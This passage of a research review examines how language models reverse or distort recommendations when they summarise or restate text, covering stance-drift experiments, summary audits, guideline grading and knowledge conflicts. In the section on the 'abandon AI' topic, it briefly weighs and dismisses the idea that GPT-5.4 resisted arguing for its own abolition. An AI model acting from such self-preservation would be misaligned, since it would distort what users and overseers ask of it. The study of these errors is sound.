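The Gemini error is also open to dispute. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared scores with and without each model's marks for its own summaries. In their published figures, including these marks reduced the human summaries' lead on all four qualities, by an average of 0.14 points for faithfulness and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the other three. By that measure self-preference was strongest on faithfulness, as Gemini wrote, but weakest on informativeness. The researchers instead emphasise that models overtook the human summaries only on coherence and conciseness. Gemini may therefore have contradicted the paper's interpretation while partly agreeing with its data, and an auditor can only call a summary a reversal if the source has one clear position.

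Two inversions in five abstracts of a single paper are too few to give a rate. The main part of the study covers thousands of documents, but it measures faithfulness on a five-point scale and does not count reversals. It does suggest that long documents are riskier. In summaries of scientific papers for general readers, human summaries scored higher for faithfulness than the models' summaries, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Clinical guidelines and court judgments are often long too.

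The most reassuring evidence comes from news. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles in February and March 2026, using the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. GPT-5.5 checked every sentence against the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

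The researchers examined 880 sentences by hand and found 19 that contradicted the article, but even most of these were not reversals. Eleven credited a statement or action to the wrong person, and six were badly worded. One of the six stated that Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with Nikki Haley or her supporters, when the article said he had made few attempts. Turning "few" into "none" is the same kind of overstatement as turning "no recommendation" into "recommends against". Another of the 19 corrected the article's wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci, which is still an error by the standard of faithfulness.

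The misattributed statements could matter more for recommendations than for news. They often arose when a browser merged two people's remarks into one sentence, so that both appeared to have said everything. If the two people disagree, the merged sentence attributes each person's view to the other. In a guideline summary, the same error could attribute a manufacturer's request to the committee that rejected it.

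Xia and colleagues also measured stance directly, using GPT-5.2 to label each article and summary as positive, neutral or negative towards the two main US parties. The browsers gave more neutral summaries to about 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and 35% of those favourable to Democrats, but gave partisan summaries to only 1.6% of neutral articles. The equivalent weakening of a recommendation would be a summary that reports firm advice as a matter of debate.

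An automatic grader can agree with human labels on most sentences and still miss many of the rare errors. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences, but the remaining 6% is about 53 sentences, nearly three times as many as the 19 that contradicted their articles.

These results look much better than those in the BBC and EBU's study, where 45% of answers had significant issues. The difference is partly due to the task, since a browser summarises one article that is already open, while the assistants in that study had to find and combine sources. It is also partly due to the unit of counting. Only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's were fully accurate, so the browsers look worse when whole summaries are counted.

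### Estimating a reversal rate from these audits

The rates from these audits are not directly comparable. About 17% of the browsers' sentences in 2026 were unsupported, compared with 1.5% of GPT-4's in the doctors' notes, but newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at an easier task. The news audit failed a sentence if any fact in it was missing from the article, even if the fact was true, and the doctors were probably more forgiving.

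The figures are more useful as upper limits. Outright reversals should fall within the 2.5% of news sentences that contradicted their articles, as long as the grader caught them. The sample checked by hand suggests that the true figure is well below that, since six of 880 sentences (0.7%) contradicted the article through bad wording. With so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%. In medical notes, 0.43% of sentences had negation errors, which roughly indicates how often a 2023 model reversed a fact. It probably reversed advice less often. The legal figure of 17% to 33% is too broad to set a useful limit.

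A benchmark for reversed recommendations would have to use documents whose recommendations are already labelled as for, against or conditional, and count how many of each kind a model reverses. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) meets part of this need by labelling legal claims as supported, refuted or not found, since a reversed holding would count as refuted. But it measures how well models detect bad claims, which doesn't show how often they write them.

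The audits also do not report errors in negative advice separately. Most statements in a consultation or news article do not advise against anything, so a low overall error rate could hide a high error rate among warnings, as in the invented audit of guideline summaries.

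## A stance passed through two model calls

Before an audit can count reversals, someone has to work out what each source recommended. Liu and colleagues avoided this step in *Stance Drift* by choosing the stances in advance. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax" and "Casinos should be banned". For each proposition, they gave a language model one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of at most 100 words that took this stance without naming it. In a separate call, they gave the same model only the proposition and the argument, and asked which of the five stances the argument took. They tested nine models and ran 100 trials for every stance and proposition, for a total of 56,000 arguments per model.

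The design imitates an exchange in which one person has AI draft a message and another has AI summarise it. Someone who asks an assistant what NICE recommends depends mainly on the summarising step, because people at NICE wrote the guideline. An error rate for the two calls together therefore includes some drafting mistakes, which a model reporting on a guideline could not make.

### The transition matrix

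The results for each model form a five-by-five transition matrix. Each row is a stance the researchers assigned, each column is a stance the second call named, and each cell is the share of the row's trials that ended in that column's stance. A perfect model would have 1 in every diagonal cell and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the matrix for GPT-5.4, averaged over all 112 propositions. The published figures combine the flips in each row, so the last column gives their total.

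| Stance assigned | Named "agree strongly" | Named "agree" | Named "neutral" | Named "disagree" | Named "disagree strongly" | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.000 | flip | flip | 0.002 |
| Agree | 0.777 | 0.147 | 0.000 | flip | flip | 0.076 |
| Neutral | took a side | took a side | 0.703 | took a side | took a side | none possible |
| Disagree | flip | flip | 0.000 | 0.136 | 0.863 | 0.001 |
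| Disagree strongly | flip | flip | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.982 | 0.011 |

The *stance preservation rate* is the mean of the five diagonal cells. For GPT-5.4 that is (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5, or 0.593. The flipping rate is the sum of the eight flip cells divided by five, which is 0.018 for GPT-5.4.

A neutral stance cannot be flipped, but the neutral row still counts as one of the five rows in the published flipping rate. The chance that a non-neutral stance is reversed is therefore 5/4 of the published rate, or about 2.3% for GPT-5.4. A model that chose its answers at random would preserve 20% of stances and flip 40% of the non-neutral ones.

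| Model | Preservation rate | Flipping rate | Flips among non-neutral starts | Stance it flipped most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.005 | 0.6% | Disagree strongly (0.016) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.018 | 2.3% | Agree (0.076) |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.052 | 6.5% | Agree (0.201) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.069 | 8.6% | Agree (0.286) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.078 | 9.8% | Disagree strongly (0.340) |
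| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.097 | 12.1% | Agree (0.264) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.103 | 12.9% | Agree strongly (0.247) |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.178 | 22.2% | Disagree strongly (0.296) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.180 | 22.5% | Disagree strongly (0.332) |

The preservation rate is a poor guide to reversals. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same rate, but Llama flipped stances more than ten times as often. GPT-5.4 preserved fewer stances than Llama-3.3-70B but flipped far fewer. A move from "agree" to "agree strongly" lowers the rate as much as a move from "agree" to "disagree", and the milder error is much more common.

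In seven of the nine models, more than half of all drift changed the strength of a stance but not its side, and in GPT-5.4 the share was 81%. All nine models turned moderate stances into strong ones more often than the reverse. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that merely had trouble judging strength would err equally in both directions. Some of this drift may be harmless, since a 100-word argument doesn't mark exactly where "agree" ends and "agree strongly" begins. It would matter more in a clinical guideline, where it could turn "consider" into "offer".

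More than four-fifths of GPT-5.4's flips began from "agree", and almost none from "disagree". Three of the other models also reversed "agree" arguments most often, but Llama-4-Maverick reversed 34% of its "disagree strongly" arguments and only 3% of its "agree" ones.

GPT-5.4's flips were also concentrated in a few topics. The paper's standard error for the 0.076 implies that the rate's standard deviation across propositions was more than twice its average. GPT-5.4 probably never reversed "agree" on most topics, and probably reversed it most of the time on a few. Someone who asked about one of those few topics could ask again and get the same reversal.

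### Where the flips happened

For one of those topics, "The use of AI should be abandoned", Liu and colleagues took 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments, 20 for each stance, and had nine people label them without help from AI, which took each person about four hours. They used the most common human label for each argument as the reference. It counted as a writing error if this label differed from the assigned stance, and as a reading error if GPT-5.4's usual label differed from the human one.

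The human readers labelled all 20 of the arguments that GPT-5.4 wrote from "agree" as "disagree", so the stance had already flipped in the writing. One argument begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Even a perfect reader would have reported the opposite of the assigned stance. If the other 80 "agree" trials on this topic went the same way, this proposition alone accounted for about an eighth of GPT-5.4's flips from "agree".

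The word "abandoned" is a likelier cause of the reversals than an unwillingness by GPT-5.4 to argue for its own abolition, an explanation the paper acknowledges sounds like science fiction. Human readers labelled all 20 of the "agree strongly" arguments as intended, so GPT-5.4 does argue for abandoning AI when told to take that side forcefully. But "abandoned" leaves little room for mild support, and a writer who only half agrees will tend to propose rules and limits, which means keeping AI.

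As a reader, GPT-5.4 made different mistakes. It labelled all 20 of the "disagree" arguments "disagree strongly", which the human majority never did. Its label also differed from the human majority's on 13 of the 20 arguments written to be neutral. Overall, individual people's labels matched the majority 74.3% of the time, while individual GPT-5.4 labels matched it 47.2% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because each person's vote counted towards the majority, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

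Most of the gap seems to be in the strength of the stance, not its direction. GPT-5.4's usual label differed from the human one on 53 of the 100 arguments. Twenty of these were the "disagree" arguments that it exaggerated, and another 19 were "agree" arguments that had flipped during writing, which it seems to have exaggerated in the same way. On this topic, GPT-5.4 reversed the stance while writing and overstated it while reading. That is mildly reassuring for people who ask about official advice, since they depend on the reading, but the study covered only one proposition, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

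### Remedies

Liu and colleagues tried most of their remedies on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. They shuffled the answer options over five readings and averaged the results, to cancel any bias toward a particular position in the list. They added three worked examples to each prompt, and had the model choose a stance in words before giving its letter. They also tried *reflection*, an instruction to compare the draft or the chosen label with what it should match and revise it if necessary.

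| Model and remedy | Preservation rate | Flipping rate | Flips from "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, default | 0.570 | 0.097 | 0.264 |
| Shuffled options | 0.569 | 0.095 | 0.255 |
| Worked examples | 0.573 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Stance in words first | 0.559 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Reflection | 0.586 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.593 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.042 | 0.192 |
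| Reflection as an impartial reviewer | 0.637 | 0.063 | 0.252 |
| The same, with medium reasoning effort | 0.775 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

None of the GPT-4o-mini remedies changed the preservation rate much, but some changed the flipping rate. Flipping increased by about three-quarters when the model first named the stance in words. This step greatly reduced flips from "agree" but caused many more from the two "disagree" stances. A developer who looked only at preservation would have judged this remedy useless rather than harmful.

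Reflection had the same effect on GPT-5.4. Preservation rose a little with each version of the instruction, while flipping more than tripled. With the impartial-reviewer wording, far fewer "agree" arguments came out as "agree strongly", but the share that came out on the opposite side grew more than the share that came out as "agree". The model may have toned its arguments down too much.

Medium reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model work through a problem before it answers, made by far the largest difference. It raised preservation from 0.637 to 0.775 and cut flips away from "agree" from 0.252 to 0.010. That drop in flips overstates the benefit, because the reflection prompt had caused most of them. Compared with the default prompt, flips away from "agree" fell from 0.076 to 0.010, and all flips fell by a little over half.

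Reasoning could succeed where reflection alone had failed because it gave GPT-5.4 somewhere to write a draft and revise it. The reflection prompts asked for a draft, a comparison and a revision, but allowed the model to output only the finished argument or a single letter. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", and developers who leave it there should encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. Liu and colleagues never tried medium effort with the default prompt, so their results cannot show whether the reviewer instruction contributed.

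But reasoning also reduced the share of neutral arguments that stayed neutral from 0.721 to 0.607, so nearly four in ten gained a stance. A model that made this error when reporting a guideline could turn "the committee makes no recommendation" into advice for or against.

Research on summaries gives less reason to expect reasoning to help. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more complete and concise summaries than similar models without reasoning, but were no more faithful and sometimes less so. One large Qwen model scored 95.3% for faithfulness without reasoning and 93.9% with it. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, had the best faithfulness scores, although reasoning improved summaries overall only in some set-ups. Both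 papers measured faithfulness in general, so reasoning could still reduce reversals while adding other errors. A model asked to name one stance also has something definite to check, unlike a model asked to summarise a document.

### Human-written text and newer models

Short debate arguments are a rough stand-in for official documents. A guideline is much longer, takes positions on many propositions and attaches conditions to them, which should make it harder to report. But a guideline usually states its verdict outright, while Liu and colleagues told the models not to state theirs. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the flipping rates in *Stance Drift* could be higher or lower than those for real recommendations.

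The newest of the nine models they tested was GPT-5.4, and none was a Claude or Gemini model. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the reading step alone, using texts the models had not written. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, both with reasoning switched off, labelled 2,584 records from Chinese conversations as in favour of a target, against it or neutral. GPT-5.6 confused "favour" with "against" in 35 records (1.4%) and Claude in 101 (3.9%). Both models mislabelled about a quarter of the records, so most of their errors involved the neutral label. This fits the results for GPT-5.4, which also misjudged how firm a position was far more often than which side it was on.

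Other models did much worse on the same records. Jev, a specialised model that picks from a fixed set of options, confused the two sides in 373 of them, although it had matched GPT-5.6 on individual English texts. Li and colleagues suspect that it has trouble working out who is replying to whom. All five models they compared also did worse on targets that, like recommendations, are complete claims instead of noun phrases, possibly because claims can contain negations or conditions.

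A higher figure comes from Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*. They gave GPT-5.2 arguments from debate websites and asked whether each supported or opposed a thesis. The model was right 91.9% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake was a reversal and the reversal rate was about 8%. Some of those mistakes may be due to the dataset, which another team extracted from the websites with automatic rules and which contains off-topic entries.

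Models can also reverse a human author's position when they rewrite the text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were told to polish social media posts or turn people's arguments into posts while keeping the author's meaning. One of them, OpenAI's recent gpt-5.6-luna, reversed the stance of between 0.5% and 21% of posts, depending on the topic and the original stance. The rate was highest for arguments against gun control, 21% of which came out in favour of it, while only 0.6% of arguments for gun control came out against it.

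Part of that 21% is probably measurement error. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored stance with an automatic classifier, which was right about 83% of the time on the original gun-control arguments. It scored a text by its similarity to typical texts on each side, so a politely reworded complaint might have been scored as support. But classifier error is less likely to explain the differences between models. On feminism, the same classifier's scores showed that gpt-5.6-luna had reversed 19% of the opposing posts and gemma-3-12b, a small open model, had reversed 61%.

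Even a request to correct grammar can reverse part of an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay in which a student writes that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and concludes that America may not be ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changes the quoted words to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit keeps the conclusion, though without its "perhaps", and the reason given for it now contradicts it.

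Abdulhai and colleagues also found drift towards neutrality, which hardly occurred in GPT-5.4's matrix. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let some of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Unlike Liu and colleagues, the writers had not given the model a stance to defend, so it could weigh both sides. Whether a model strengthens or weakens a position probably depends a good deal on what the user asked it to write.

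The cause of the flips is still unclear. Liu and colleagues looked through the arguments and noticed that flips often occurred alongside negation, cautious wording and words such as "ban". They did not vary any of these while holding the rest of the text constant, so these are only possible causes.

### More than two calls

An official recommendation may pass through several models before it reaches a reader, for instance when an assistant summarises an article that another model helped to write. The GPT-5.4 matrix gives a rough estimate of the effect, assuming its average rates hold each time. After a second round of writing and reading, only about 2% of messages that began as "agree" would still be "agree". The share on the opposite side would rise only from 7.6% to just under 9%, because most messages would already have reached "agree strongly", which GPT-5.4 almost never reversed. The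 results would differ for the topics on which GPT-5.4 reverses the stance most often.

However, real chains do not necessarily push messages towards the extremes. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), texts about artificial sweeteners went through 100 successive calls to a Gemini model, each with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The ten starting texts ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended close to the same moderate level of confidence. The cautious ones became firmer, as in *Stance Drift*, but the forceful ones became weaker. Liu and colleagues asked for an argument, which invites advocacy and may explain much of the exaggeration they found. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored how certain each text sounded, not which side it took, so their results do not show whether reversals accumulate.

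*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly passed texts through chains of translations, found that longer chains often distorted the content more. Stricter prompts and a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, limited the distortion. But when Liu and colleagues recalculated GPT-4o-mini's results with the randomness removed from the second call, preservation only rose from 0.570 to 0.571. They left the randomness in the first call unchanged, and in their human check, the flips came from that call.

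## Hedged and conditional recommendations

Most of GPT-5.4's flips in the two-call experiment began from mild agreement, which is common in official advice. Panels usually express mild agreement with a formal grade, and a model reporting the advice has to get that grade right too.

### How official bodies grade advice

Many guideline panels use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate their certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately recommend for or against a treatment, either strongly or weakly. Strong recommendations typically begin "we recommend" and weak ones "we suggest". A weak recommendation for a treatment means that most people in that situation would probably want it, but many would not.

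GRADE panels also call a weak recommendation "conditional", even when it applies to every patient the guideline covers. A model could easily confuse such a recommendation with advice that holds only for some people.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms, uses letters.

| Grade | What the Task Force is telling clinicians | Stance |
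|---|---|---|
| A | Offer the service; the net benefit is almost certainly substantial | For |
| B | Offer the service; the net benefit is probably at least moderate | For |
| C | Offer it selectively, depending on the patient; the net benefit is small | Weakly for |
| D | The Task Force recommends against the service | Against |
| I | The evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms | Neither |

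The Task Force's D is a recommendation against a service, not a low pass as in school marks, and its I does not rank below D. Other schemes use the same letters differently. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave some models instructions that include a table in which grade D means advice based on expert opinion. A model that read the Task Force's D that way would turn a recommendation against a service into weakly supported advice for it.

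A wrong letter grade can also cost a patient money. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) explains that USPSTF grades determine which services most US insurers must cover without a copay.

### An I statement and a conditional recommendation

In 2023 the Task Force issued an I statement on skin cancer screening. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to assess the benefits and harms of having a clinician examine the skin of adolescents and adults without symptoms.

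The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 advice on starting daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke depends on age and risk. For adults aged 40 to 59 whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%, the Task Force gives starting aspirin a C grade and says the decision should be an individual one. For adults aged 60 or over, it gives a D grade.

| Source | Wrong report | What changed |
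|---|---|---|
| Skin checks (I) | The Task Force recommends against skin checks. | A new stance where the source had none |
| Skin checks (I) | The Task Force found that skin checks make no difference. | Missing evidence became a finding |
| Aspirin, 40 to 59 at higher risk (C) | People in this group should start taking aspirin. | Shift of strength |
| Aspirin, 40 to 59 at higher risk (C) | The Task Force advises this group not to start aspirin. | Full reversal |
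| Aspirin, both groups | The Task Force recommends against starting aspirin to prevent heart disease. | Right at 65; full reversal for a 50-year-old at higher risk |
| Aspirin, both groups | Whether to start aspirin is an individual decision. | Right for a 50-year-old at higher risk; full reversal at 65 |

A model could misreport the C grade for aspirin in two opposite ways. It may drop the hedge and report weak support as firm support, which overstates the recommendation without reversing it. Or it may reverse the recommendation and report weak support as rejection, because a statement about a small benefit and a risk of bleeding sounds like a warning.

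The last two rows involve a lost condition rather than a lost hedge. A lost condition may also have caused Gemini's error about the NHS's two-part advice on vaping.

### Evidence that summaries drop limits

The largest study of the first kind of error is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. Two coders checked whether each text's conclusions were broader than its data in any of three ways:

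- It dropped a number or a limited group, so that a result about the study's participants became a claim about "patients" in general.
- It moved from the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" became "is associated with".
- It turned a finding into advice about what people should do.

An abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary overgeneralized this result, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in that group. It left out the doses, the time limit and the result on body mass.

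The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | not applicable |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

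Across the abstract summaries, the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Every model in the table except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

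The human summaries used for comparison came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians in which experts had summarized the same 100 medical articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained one, for example, about 55% of the models' would, which is less than three times the experts' share. The comparison left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

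Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are too narrow a baseline. Journals require them to be brief and cautious, and researchers go further in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to interpret results, so some of what the study counts as error may be ordinary scientific inference. Grawitch also tried the study's prompts on the paper itself with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalization. The test covered only one paper, but it is a reason not to assume that rates from early 2025 still hold.

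The objection is persuasive for a change of tense, which many readers would never notice, but much weaker for official advice. The panel chose between "we suggest" and "we recommend" as part of its decision, so a summary that removes the difference misreports what the panel decided.

However, most of the errors that Peters and Chin-Yee counted did not concern advice. In the older models, for which they break errors down by type, at most 5% of summaries turned a finding into advice, and about as many turned advice into a plain finding. Dropped numbers and changes of tense were far more common.

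None of the three error types involves reversing a result. When LLaMA 3.3 summarised a trial in which aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin, it called enoxaparin "more effective". This swaps the order of the comparison but reports the result correctly. The coding could not have caught many reversals, because a summary that reversed a result but used the past tense and kept the numbers would have counted as properly restricted.

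*SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. The frequency of hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while that of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" hardly changed. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges from researchers' drafts, but it could also reflect changing fashions in the field.

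*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) looked at shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Summarising removed conversational hedges but slightly increased formal ones. Guidelines use formal hedges, so a summary could be more likely to keep a "may" from a guideline than a "sort of" from a consultation.

### Changed verdicts in product reviews

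Product reviews are closer to recommendations than most research findings are, because a review usually tells the reader whether to buy. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise Amazon reviews and broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentiment of each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

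An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covers four of the models and breaks the changes down by direction. Its overall figure is 21.86%. Flips in the table are the sum of shifts from positive to negative and from negative to positive.

| Model | Reviews: any change | Reviews: flips | Interviews: any change | Interviews: flips |
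|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 1.6% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 2.1% | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 2.6% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 4.0% | 26.2% | 0.8% |

On average, about 1.5% of summaries flipped, or one in fifteen of those that changed. Nearly all the other changes were to or from neutral. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would be like reporting a recommendation as "the panel sees arguments on both sides".

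Reviews flipped from negative to positive more often than the reverse. These percentages are shares of all reviews, so they understate how often negative reviews flipped. If a quarter of the reviews were negative, GPT-3.5-turbo's 1.4% would mean that about one in 18 negative reviews became positive.

Labelling errors could account for many of the milder changes. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. A change is measured by comparing the review's label with the summary's. If each label were independently wrong 8% of the time, the two would disagree in up to 15% of cases even if every summary were perfect, which is roughly the rate of change for three of the four models. But the review and summary have the same content, so the labels would often be wrong in the same way, and labelling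 errors probably cause less disagreement than that.

One of the paper's examples suggests that a summary can be labelled differently from the original review and still report the same verdict. In the review, a customer praises a tablet at length, lists its faults and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative, but the summary, like the review, says that the customer will return the tablet.

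The study also tested how changed summaries affect readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

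The university says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely. More importantly, the researchers picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the result shows that such a change can strongly affect a decision but does not measure the effect of a typical summary. One peer reviewer pointed out that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so people might change the tone of a review as often as these models did.

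### Conclusions that models make too definite

An I statement has no direction to reverse, but a model can still report it as if it had one. The closest test of this is MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions that Polzak and colleagues drew from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteers assess the evidence on medical treatments. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The models received the studies behind the review, but not the review, and had to choose one of five answers.

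DeepSeek V3, the best of the 24 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Some kinds of conclusion were considerably harder than others.

| Cochrane's conclusion | How well models matched it on average |
|---|---|
| Higher or lower | Best |
| No difference | Somewhat worse |
| Insufficient data | Somewhat worse |
| Uncertain effect | Worst |

Models that scored above 40% overall tended not to call an effect uncertain and often confused uncertainty with "no difference". All 24 models wrongly answered a question that compared isolating school contacts of people with COVID-19 for ten days with letting them attend if they tested negative each day. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, partly because many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference. It cited a rate ratio of 0.96 with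 a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which is consistent with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. It also used figures for infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections. A head teacher told that there was no difference could reasonably end isolation, which the uncertain evidence does not justify.

Models also reported effects where Cochrane had found none. One review found that methylphenidate made no difference to fatigue, but DeepSeek V3 concluded from a single trial that the drug reduced fatigue. Sometimes the models' conclusions were too cautious. When two studies of surgical drainage disagreed, DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain, although Cochrane had pooled the results and found no difference.

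Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak evidence. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with Cochrane's answer and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed. The models' accuracy also rose with the Cochrane reviewers' certainty in the evidence, which is better support for the conclusion. Telling the models to grade each study did not remove this pattern, and it cut DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy by nearly 20%.

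The test is weaker evidence about hedges than it might seem. The researchers labelled "X may reduce Y" as "lower", the same as "X reduces Y", so a model was not penalized for dropping "may". They also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers found a difference but were very unsure of it, which are the conclusions most like a weak recommendation.

Drawing a conclusion from several studies is also a different task from reporting one that a panel has written. *MedMeta* (2026), a later benchmark on combining medical studies, calls this fundamentally different from reasoning over a single document. The models in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would handle an I statement.

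Extracting a grade that is already on the page seems much easier. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), people checked details that software had extracted from guidelines. The strength of the recommendation was the least reliable detail, but it was still fully correct in 94.48% of samples. Errors in about one sample in 18 are not negligible, but they do not show that the advice was reversed, because an error could be recording "strong" instead of "weak".

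### Why hedging explains only some reversals

GPT-5.4 rarely flipped firm advice, as expected if hedged wording were the main cause of reversals. But Llama-4-Maverick flipped strong disagreement far more often than mild agreement, and the incidents involving real advice also involved firm wording, in the NHS's advice to smokers and the hospital's seizure list.

Conditions are a more convincing explanation for reversals than hedges, because a model can reverse a conditional recommendation just by leaving out an age or a diagnosis, whereas reversing a hedged one requires replacing mild support with opposition. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models drop this kind of detail. A summary of the aspirin advice that omits "60 or over" reverses the recommendation for a 50-year-old at higher risk.

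Hedging alone therefore probably explains many changes in strength and a minority of full reversals, though none of these studies isolated its effect. Researchers could test this directly with minimal pairs built from real guidelines. They would write the same advice as "we recommend", "we suggest" and "we suggest against", with and without an age limit, and count how often a model reverses each version. If the model reversed "we suggest" no more often than "we recommend", hedging would not be the cause of the reversals.

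## Sources that contradict what the model already believes

A model can read a recommendation correctly and still reverse it if it answers from what it learned in training instead of from the document. Researchers call the clash between a supplied text and a model's prior belief a *knowledge conflict*. In most experiments, current models follow the text, but the wording of the question can change that almost completely.

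### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask a model a question with no document and record its answer. They then ask again with a document that supports a different answer. The model can keep its first answer, switch to the document's, or give a third. The first question needs a separate conversation, because a model that can see the document may not give the answer it would have given alone. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its method asks for the model's belief while the document is already visible.

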